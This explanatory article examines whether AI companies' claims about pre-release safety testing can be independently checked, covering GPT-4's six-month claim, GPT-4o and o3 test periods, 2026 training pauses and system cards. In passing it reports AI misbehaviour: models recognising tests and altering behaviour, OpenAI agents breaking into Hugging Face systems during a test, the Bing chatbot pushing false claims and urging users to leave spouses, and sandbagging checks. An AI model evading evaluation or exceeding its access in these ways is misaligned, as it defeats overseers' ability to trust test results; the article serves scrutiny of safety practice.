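# Can an AI company's claims about safety testing before release be independently verified?

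## What the claim says and what checking it would mean

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release, and most publish some account of this pre-deployment testing. The account can range from one sentence on a product page to a hundred-page technical document. Outsiders mostly have to trust it, because the model, the test results and the people who ran the tests are all inside the company. Independent verification means that someone who does not answer to the company checks the account against evidence other than the company's word.

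The best-known claim of this kind is about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in March 2023. OpenAI wrote on the model's product page, "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned." Roughly, an aligned model does what people want and avoids what they don't want. The claim is harder to check than it looks, because OpenAI has described the same period in several other ways, and the descriptions don't all refer to the same thing.

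### One claim in several wordings

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had "spent 6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", using lessons from its adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2023) copied that wording onto his blog on 14 March, the day of the launch, which confirms its date. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave the period as "more than 6 months", starting when GPT-4 "finished training". In the same post, OpenAI also wrote that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy" the model in order to understand its capabilities, benefits and risks. Claiming to have worked on a model for six months is different from claiming to have delayed its release for that long, though the two periods can overlap.

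OpenAI also changed the number of months it reported. The first version of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". A later copy of the safety part, the *GPT-4 System Card*, changed this to "six months" and added a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, began sooner. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model at one point in its training.) Both numbers could be true, because a company that starts some of the work earlier than the rest can honestly count from either date.

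Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, gave the account that most changes the claim's meaning. In an interview for Fortune on the day of the launch, he said that OpenAI spent about six months fine-tuning the model to be both safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). Making a model easier to use is ordinary product work, so Lowe's account suggests that the six months were largely the time it took to finish the product, and that safety was a large part of that work.

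Other people's retellings changed the claim in the opposite direction. In May 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing that the company delayed GPT-4 for more than six months to ensure its reliability. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a later article about a different model, describes the period as "six months of testing", which is narrower than anything OpenAI wrote in 2023.

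A commenter in the forum thread *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months* offered two explanations, both openly guesses. GPT-4 may have been ready for release while OpenAI ran extra tests, or it may simply take six months to make a raw model useful, with safety tests running in parallel and adding little time. Lowe's account fits the second explanation better, but OpenAI did have a usable early version before the launch version, so it may also have held the model back to some extent.

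### From training to release

Developers train a model like GPT-4 in stages. In pre-training, they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model already has most of its eventual ability but is awkward to use. OpenAI noted that the GPT-4 base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's main method, described in the technical report, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human trainers wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model to imitate them. The trainers also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much an average trainer would like a given answer. The company then trained GPT-4 to produce answers with high predicted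 scores. For some prompts, it added another score by having GPT-4 itself grade each answer against a written rubric. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

At the same time, OpenAI used red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. It began recruiting outside experts for this in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. In each round, the experts attacked a version of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain it or tighten its other defences before testing started again. The company then added further safeguards around the model, such as usage policies and classifiers that flag abuse. By late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers were layering safeguards in this way as a strategy called "defence-in-depth", to limit the damage when any one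 of them fails.

A company can start using a model well before releasing it to the public. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said its staff had already been using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming. A developer's use of its own model within the company is called internal deployment.

Almost all of this work improves both safety and the product. A trainer may rank one answer above another because it is harmless, correct, or just pleasant to read, and the reward model is trained on the ranking whatever the reason. A model that invents fewer facts is safer to rely on and also easier to sell. OpenAI had seen this overlap before GPT-4. Fortune (2022) reported that reviewers and trial customers much preferred InstructGPT, a version of the earlier GPT-3 with this kind of training, and it was also the safer model. In its April 2023 post, OpenAI argued that improvements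 in safety and capability "should go hand in hand".

So OpenAI probably has no set of accounts that separates six months of safety work from everything else. The company's description does get some support from GPT-4's exam results, which post-training barely changed. OpenAI reported an average of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF, so in that narrow sense the period did not go into making the model more capable. A company would find this harder to argue in 2026 because, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability gains now come increasingly from post-training.

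### The five parts of the claim

The claim "Six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned" contains several assertions, some explicit and some that readers will naturally infer. Evidence that settles one may not help settle another.

| Part | The question | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long did the work last? | Dated records of when the work began and ended | Proof of a later start, an earlier end or a long gap |
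| Effort | How many people and how much computing power went into it? | Staff time records, testers' invoices, logs of computer use | Records of a handful of staff, or of little computing |
| Content | Which work did the company do? | Test plans, training records, testers' own accounts | Missing tests, or records of mostly unrelated product work |
| Results | What changed in the model? | The same tests on versions from before and after the work | A fair repeat in which the change disappears |
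| Sufficiency | Was it enough to justify release? | A standard fixed in advance, and evidence that the model meets it | Serious failures under that standard, or tests too weak to find them |

Duration is the only part of the claim to which OpenAI attached a number, and it may be the least informative of the five parts. The starting point is unclear, because "finished training" could mean the end of pre-training or the end of post-training. Lowe's version suggests that OpenAI meant the end of pre-training. Even if the dates were settled, the claim would be true whether three people worked in their spare time for those six months or a whole department did.

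Outsiders know a little about how much work the external experts did and almost nothing about how much the staff did. The Financial Times (2023) reported that the experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for fifty people, the external testing took between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. The upper figure is about one person's working year and would have cost about $200,000. That is real work by people with rare expertise, but much less than a reader might picture on hearing "six months" and "over 50 experts" together. As for computing power, OpenAI withheld even the amount it used for training, citing competition and safety.

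OpenAI disclosed far more about what the work involved. In the system card and the technical report, it described in some detail the red teaming, the training for refusals and the work to reduce invented facts. But a reader can't tell from these descriptions how the time was divided. OpenAI may have done everything it described and still spent most of the months on something else.

The size of a reported improvement depends on what it is measured against. On its product page, OpenAI said GPT-4 gave 82% fewer responses to disallowed requests and 40% more factual responses than GPT-3.5, an earlier model. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 before the six months of work began. Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn that the model's greater size and larger training data seemed to explain part of its better accuracy. A test of what the six months achieved would compare an early GPT-4 with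 the launch version. OpenAI published some comparisons of this type. On tests of factual accuracy, it reported a score of about 60% after its measures against invented facts, compared with 30% for an earlier version of the model.

Sufficiency is the hardest part to check because it depends on a standard, which the claim doesn't give. When Kahn asked about the decision to release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He explained that OpenAI had judged its safeguards effective enough to go ahead. An outsider can assess that judgement only after learning what "enough" meant. OpenAI had at least one reason to wait longer. It worried that the launch would speed up a race between AI developers, and the forecasters it recruited predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce that risk, as OpenAI disclosed in the system card.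 Some developers now write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

### Work done and safety achieved

Even if an investigator with full access confirmed everything OpenAI wrote about the six months, including the dates, staff, tests and improvements, that would not show that GPT-4 was safe. It would show that OpenAI followed the process it described, and a diligent process can still produce an unsafe model.

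OpenAI and its testers acknowledged this gap in the case of GPT-4. OpenAI called its own safeguards "limited" and in some cases "brittle". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found the versions it examined ineffective at this. But ARC had no access to the final version and could not fine-tune the ones it had, and OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the released model would need both. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* quotes ARC calling its own testing "insufficient for many reasons" and another tester, Aviv Ovadya, saying that "red teaming alone is not enough". None of this contradicts the six-month claim, since the testers did the work but thought it left the main question open.

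A more general weakness of tests is that a pass shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find a failure. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability or its worst behaviour. A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report, reports its scientists' warning that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A company could then report its test results honestly and still mislead both itself and others about how the model behaves in real use.

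### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The weakest evidence is the company's bare statement. The GPT-4 sentence is one example, and companies still make such statements. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) much better than its predecessor did, and that it knew this from "offline tests" and from internal and external jailbreak testing. Readers learn from this what OpenAI believes and roughly why.

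A published document such as a system card is still the company's own account, but a detailed one gives outsiders more chances to spot inconsistencies. For instance, anyone can see that the figure changed from eight months to six because OpenAI published both versions.

A repeat test is the first kind of check to include observations by someone other than the developer. An external evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer (OpenAI's word is "assessor"), tests the model directly. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since the launch of GPT-4. It also says these evaluations were of early checkpoints. The version an evaluator tests may therefore differ from the one the public gets.

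Inspecting records can give an evaluator evidence that no test of the model can, such as staff messages, logs of internal tests, and the model's chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer (called "raw" if nobody has edited or summarised it). The company usually controls which records the evaluator sees, and it may ask for redaction, the removal of material from the report before publication. An evaluator that cannot check a fact itself may have to rely on a company attestation, a formal statement by the company that the fact is true, which leaves only the company's word as evidence on that point. An audit measures the company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public evidence. Audits vary greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, includes a scale of assurance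 levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support given its access, depth and duration.

Continuous access provides the strongest evidence. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its internal systems, records or staff, and can watch the testing as it happens instead of reconstructing it later from whatever the company kept.

This ranking is rough because it depends on which part of a claim is in doubt. An outsider who repeats the tests on a released model can learn a good deal about the results, but nothing about whether the company spent six months or six weeks on testing. A few dated payroll records would help show how long the testing took, but not what it found.

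## What a stated number of months shows

Anyone can start checking a claim about months of testing by using public dates. The useful ones are when training ended, when outsiders first got access, when the last tests ran and on which version, when customers first used the model, and when it was released. Companies rarely publish these dates together, so an outsider has to collect them from system cards, partners' announcements and press reports. The dates show the longest that testing of the trained model could have lasted, and sometimes that customers were already using the model during testing.

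### GPT-4 from August to March

OpenAI supplied most of the dates for GPT-4 in its technical report and system card. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the owner of the Bing search engine, supplied the others, including one for an event it had previously denied.

| Date | Event | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training; OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts | OpenAI |
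| Late 2022 (probably) | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in Bing in India | Microsoft, after an earlier denial |
| Early February 2023 | A public preview of the new Bing runs on an early GPT-4 | Microsoft, five weeks later |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI runs adversarial tests on the launch version | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Anyone who was watching |

OpenAI wrote that it had been working on GPT-4 and its release plan "since early August". From then to 14 March is a little over seven months, so "more than 6 months" is accurate and "six months" is a slight understatement. OpenAI's original figure of eight months implies a start in mid-July, before training had finished, so it must include some work on earlier checkpoints.

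So the dates fit the claim, but OpenAI is the source of both, and an outsider can't see when a training run ends. Microsoft has said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with it in the summer of 2022, which gives the dates some support. The outside experts could also say when they first got access. Neither account would show how much testing was done in the months that followed.

The end of the period is not entirely clear, because members of the public were using a form of GPT-4 before its launch. Microsoft confirmed in the week of the launch that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Public use therefore began by early February, almost exactly six months after early August. For people in the Bing preview, the last five weeks of OpenAI's safety period came after release. By the week of the launch, the chatbot was already notorious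 for insisting on false information and trying to talk users into leaving their spouses.

Some customers may have had the model much earlier. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. It reportedly did this against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the safety board the two companies had set up to review models before release. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, had told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but Microsoft confirmed after the New Yorker published that it was.

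The date of that test is still partly a guess. Futurism reported that a Bing chatbot was on trial in India at the end of 2022, with testers complaining on Microsoft's forum by late November, but it did not name the model. In 2023, when asked about the trial, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". If the testers who complained in November were using GPT-4, customers had it less than four months after it finished training.

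Microsoft has also written that the joint board reviewed GPT-4, and that such reviews come before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". The board may well have reviewed GPT-4 before the worldwide launch, but according to the New Yorker, at least one customer had used the model before the review. A reader of Microsoft's statement would have concluded that none had, because public dates include only what companies and journalists report.

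OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. It said it had already tested several similar versions. Four days is enough time to notice a gross failure and postpone the release, but probably too little to retrain the model and test it again.

The outside experts worked with the early version and with precursors of the launch version. ARC used these earlier models to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself. OpenAI wrote that the final model could take in longer texts and solve problems better than the models ARC tested, and that weaknesses in these areas were among the things that had limited the earlier models. ARC's reassuring result therefore applied to models that were worse at the task ARC was testing. The seven months cover a series of related models, and the released one may have existed for only a small part of that time.

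### Time before release is not delay

Even if every date in the table were beyond dispute, the claim would not establish whether safety work delayed GPT-4's release. A delay is the time between when a company would otherwise have released a model and when it did, and nobody can observe the first date.

Suppose a company needs five months to turn a raw model into a usable product, and safety work that starts at the same time takes six months. The safety work delays the release by one month. If the product work takes seven months instead, the safety work causes no delay, even though the testers do just as much work. Six months of safety work delays the release by six months only if it starts after the product is finished.

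The evidence is mixed on whether safety work delayed GPT-4's release. Lowe described the period as partly product work, which suggests that much of the time would have passed anyway. OpenAI's remark that the early version refused harmless requests and hedged too much suggests the same, because a company would want to fix those problems before selling the product. But Microsoft evidently thought an early version was good enough for the public five weeks before OpenAI's launch, so OpenAI could probably have launched at about the same time if it had accepted Microsoft's standard. It may have used those weeks for more safety work, or it may have had commercial reasons to let its partner go first.

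OpenAI claimed that some of the wait was deliberate, and that one reason was its worry about a race between developers. It did not say how much sooner it would have launched without that worry.

A second model gives more reason to doubt that the time between training and release measures safety work. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* covers GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI also finished training this model in 2022, but made it widely available only after the text version. Counted from the end of training, GPT-4V had the longer safety period. The number of months doesn't show whether OpenAI needed the extra time to deal with the risks of image inputs, was short of computing power, or gave the feature a lower priority.

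The best evidence of a delay would be a launch plan written before the testing. If OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in December, and a later memo moved the date because of what testers had found, the two documents would strongly support the claim that testing delayed the release. An outsider would need to see both and have some assurance that nobody had backdated them, which cryptographic timestamps could help provide.

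### GPT-4o: one week or four months

For GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, public sources give two very different testing periods.

The shorter one comes from a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal carried. The article covered the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on measuring catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. According to the article, testers compressed these evaluations into a single week, under pressure to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. One of the Post's anonymous sources complained that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

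A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously like the critics, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said that this was enough time to complete them, though the schedule had been "squeezed", and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". The two sides agreed on the duration but disagreed about whether it was sufficient. Reports like this usually contain only anonymous criticism and a denial, and outsiders rarely get a better-supported figure than this one without seeing records.

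The same team member described a "fallback plan", which he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This is an unusually clear answer to the question of delay. Under the plan, bad results would have changed which version OpenAI launched in May, but not the date. (Held said that OpenAI did hold back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, so part of the product waited.)

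He also said that the team had rehearsed for several weeks and had booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Based on the hours and pay that the Financial Times reported in 2023, the outside experts on GPT-4 probably cost no more than that in total. The two groups did different kinds of work and the figures are rough, but OpenAI may well have spent more on outside labour for GPT-4o's one hurried week than for GPT-4's six months.

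The longer period appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI reported there that more than 100 external red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that period came before the launch and about six came after it, yet OpenAI introduced the card as an account of "safety work carried out prior to releasing GPT-4o".

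An innocent explanation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages, with text and images first and the new voice mode later. The final phase of red teaming used the voice mode in the iPhone app, so all of the testing could be described as coming before the release of some part of GPT-4o. But a reader who took the whole period as testing before the May launch would overstate the length of that testing by more than half.

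The number of testers has the same problem. A week after the launch, OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. By August the figure was more than 100. The card divides the work into four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 red teamers, but gives dates only for the programme as a whole. So an outsider can't work out how many people had tested the text and image functions before the public got them.

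OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run the catastrophic-risk evaluations throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week that the Post described may have been that sweep. If so, the two accounts agree, but readers could not have learned from the card that the sweep took a week.

### How long outside testers get

In its post of May 2024, OpenAI also said that it would need to introduce "additional time for safety testing before major launches". Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the same report, said that some testers had less than a week and that one of them called this "reckless". The model being tested was o3, a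 reasoning model. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on one newspaper's sources, so the repetition adds no evidence.

The headline contrast between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 compares different kinds of period. The six months ran from the end of GPT-4's training to its release, while the days were the time that particular testers had with o3. GPT-4's outside experts each put in about one working week at most, but they could come back to later versions and think in between, which a tester with a few days cannot do. That may matter a good deal. According to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a brief and rather loose summary of the same report, some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only after two months.

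OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, as The Decoder reported. The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run by itself, since a company can put ten thousand existing questions to a new model overnight. Automation does less to speed up the search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some slow and expensive tests only on older models. In these tests, specialists fine-tune a model to see how dangerous it could become. If the report is right, OpenAI saved some of the time by leaving tests out.

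METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC's testing team, has also spoken on the record about testing o3 and the smaller o4-mini before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' abilities would have produced higher scores, so its results are best read as a minimum for what o3 could do.

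METR had about ten days with o1, an earlier reasoning model, and could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in that time. Small changes to the scaffold were still producing large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR received access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release. For o3, OpenAI chose "more than 2 weeks" from a list on which the next option was more than three weeks. This answer is compatible with the Financial Times report because it describes only the evaluator with the longest access. OpenAI also said that it capped how many queries evaluators could send, so their testing was limited by volume as well as time.

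In the same survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose "more than 3 weeks", the longer of the two periods, but declined to name its evaluators. Outsiders therefore can't ask the evaluators to confirm the answer, which makes it the harder of the two to check. Elon Musk's company xAI answered that it had commissioned no such tests.

Comparable figures are hard to find for the leading models of 2026. For example, to compare the external jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra with outsiders' access to o3, a reader would need to know when each tester's access began and ended and which version they had. Without such dates, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise of more time.

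The dispute over o3 was also partly about which version was tested. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, called it "bad practice" to evaluate one model and release another. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and it told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. That may be true, but only OpenAI can compare the tested and final versions directly. A little further training can change how readily a model refuses a request while leaving almost everything else the same, so the size of the change is a poor guide to whether the old test results still hold.

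### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to say how long they had paused work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. On 31 August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments for "several weeks".

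Claims about a pause are the same kind of claim as the six months, but they are harder to check because outsiders have no released model to examine. They have only the dates of the announcements and perhaps a gap between product releases. That gap is weak evidence, since a company may release a model long after training it.

The wording is also vague. OpenAI's pause covered "deployment-focused" training, and OpenAI decides which training counts as that. It could have used every chip for other work throughout the two weeks, and the statement would still be true. Anthropic's "several weeks" could mean three or eight. The counterfactual problem applies here too, because a two-week pause delays a project by two weeks only if the rest of the project could not proceed without the paused work.

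The companies' own systems should contain good evidence on this. The software that assigns jobs to chips normally records when each training run starts and stops, and an investigator could compare those records with the instructions that staff received. From outside, the best sign might be a data centre's electricity use, but the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, and an observer couldn't distinguish that from training with a power meter. Both companies may have done exactly what they described, but for now the public has only their statements to go on.

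### What to count instead

Calendar time doesn't measure how much work people did or how good it was. For example, METR tested several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, so METR could have spent as many months on it as it liked. METR reported that it spent "roughly one workday" on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier ones, and that it let DeepSeek-R1 process up to 8 million tokens (fragments of words) per run. A reader can learn how hard METR tried from those two figures, but not from the length of its access.

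AI companies could publish the same for their own tests. The simplest figure would be staff-days, ideally with separate totals for safety specialists and for people who were mainly improving the product. A company could be generous about whom it counts as a safety specialist, but even a generous total would give outsiders some idea of the scale.

A full list of the checkpoints tested, with dates and the tests run on each, would show which results came from the released model and which came from earlier versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 mainly compares two versions, the early one and the launch one, although the company tested several others.

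The number of problems found and fixed comes closest to measuring the quality of testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI published pairs of answers in which the early version complied with a dangerous request and the launch version refused, and it said it had picked the examples to illustrate its points. The pairs don't show how many problems the testers reported or how many OpenAI chose not to fix. A single total would be ambiguous, since a high number can mean careful testers or a bad model. The dates of the discoveries would be more useful. If testers were still finding serious new problems as often in the last week as in the first, the company stopped too early, however many months it had tested.

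A company can also state the time between the last test and the release, which was four days for GPT-4 if the tests of 10 March were the last. A very short gap suggests the company could not have done much about a bad result, unless it had a tested older version ready, as OpenAI says it had for GPT-4o. A long gap gives the company time to respond, but also time to change the model again, so a company that publishes this figure should also say whether it changed the model after the last test.

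## What system cards let a reader check

If a company published its staff-days and the dates of its last tests, it would probably put them in the system card, which is usually its fullest public account of how it tested a model. Some statements in a system card are much easier to check than others.

### What a card contains

System cards grew out of the much smaller "model card" that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the 2019 template covered ethical considerations but had no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers have since added these in their own ways, and the results vary widely. Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model of autumn 2026, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi, a blogger who reviews the major companies' cards at length. R&D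 World reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at hacking for general release, was 245 pages long.

A system card's length is a poor guide to how much a reader can check. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. But he found Google's 217 pages frustrating, because he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

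OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, users under 18, and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). It also covers whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for instance when its search tool is broken. Anthropic's system cards also include its assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules for models that might cause catastrophes.

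One card may cover two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company describes as the same model with different safeguards, so a reader has to check which of the two a result applies to. Information about one model may also be spread across several cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader needs all three documents to learn what OpenAI did for GPT-5.2.

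The company decides what goes into a system card and reviews even the sections written by outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR signed off on the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve even the post on METR's own website, a requirement METR (2026) attributed to the sensitive information it had received. These arrangements don't mean that either company changed a finding, but readers can't compare the first draft with the final version to check.

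Some statements in a card are measurements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic reported that 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. An investigator could ask the participants or repeat the exercise with new ones.

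Other statements are judgements. Anthropic concluded from its biological tests that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Repeating the tests would not show whether that conclusion was right because, as thezvi complained, it is unclear what higher number would have changed it.

System cards also contain promises, which a reader can check only by waiting and reading the exact words. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic made a commitment about "all future frontier models" more capable than that one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first gave this as "all future models", and the company restored the word "frontier" on 10 February. The word matters if Anthropic itself decides which of its models count as frontier models.

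### One claim from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) states that Anthropic's internal measures had not shown a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" of its development work, and that the results of external testing were consistent with this. The concern is that AI may speed up the development of better AI until safety measures can't keep pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of the pace of development as a threshold.

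| Link | What the passage gives | What the passage leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No sustained doubling that is due to AI | How long "sustained" is, and how Anthropic separates AI's share from other causes |
| Test | "Internal measures" | Which measures |
| Sample size | Nothing | How many models and test results the estimate uses |
| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | Which checkpoint, and whether the measures include unreleased models |
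| Threshold | A factor of 2 | Whether Anthropic expects to reach it soon |
| Result | Not shown to be at the threshold | The estimate and its margin of error |
| Outside check | "External testing", with consistent findings | Who tested, for how long, and whether they tested this claim |

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The pace of progress is the slope of the line when each model's number is plotted against time, and dividing the recent slope by the earlier one gives the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the Opus 5.5 card that progress had accelerated by a factor of at least 1.5.

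On this measure, the sample size that matters most is the number of models. A company may put thousands of questions to each one and still have only a few points from which to draw the recent line. That leaves wide margins of error, as later estimates showed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

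The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training one of the internal models in July, two months before it published the Opus 5.5 card. A trend line based only on public models would miss such a model until the company released it.

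The outside check was real but limited. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and a firm called Frontier Design among the company's external evaluators. METR worked unpaid and tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. But METR called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that it "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Five tasks can show a good deal about a model's skill at research, but the pace of research across a company also depends on how its staff use the model and how much computing power they have. METR's findings could easily be consistent with Anthropic's claim without testing it rigorously.

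In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. A public reader would therefore have had trouble tracing the basis for the report's conclusion too.

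METR later attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Applying that share to METR's central estimate of 1.9 makes AI responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, or an acceleration of roughly 1.7 times, which is below the twofold threshold. Applying it to METR's upper figure of 2.8 gives about 2.4, which is above the threshold. These are October figures and the arithmetic is crude, but they suggest that Anthropic's measures neither showed a doubling nor ruled one out. The system card's September claim was therefore probably accurate, but readers didn't have enough evidence to conclude from it that no doubling had happened.

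The sentence in the card also covers only what Anthropic had observed, while the RSP threshold applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration. In its November card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and still did not treat the threshold as met. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. A day after the model's release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Both thezvi and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

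Companies can make their claims much easier to trace by stating the sample size, how the sample was selected and which model versions it covered. Anthropic did this in the Opus 4.6 card when it described a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. According to a passage in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company drew a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots of the model and the final one.

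### Scores for completeness

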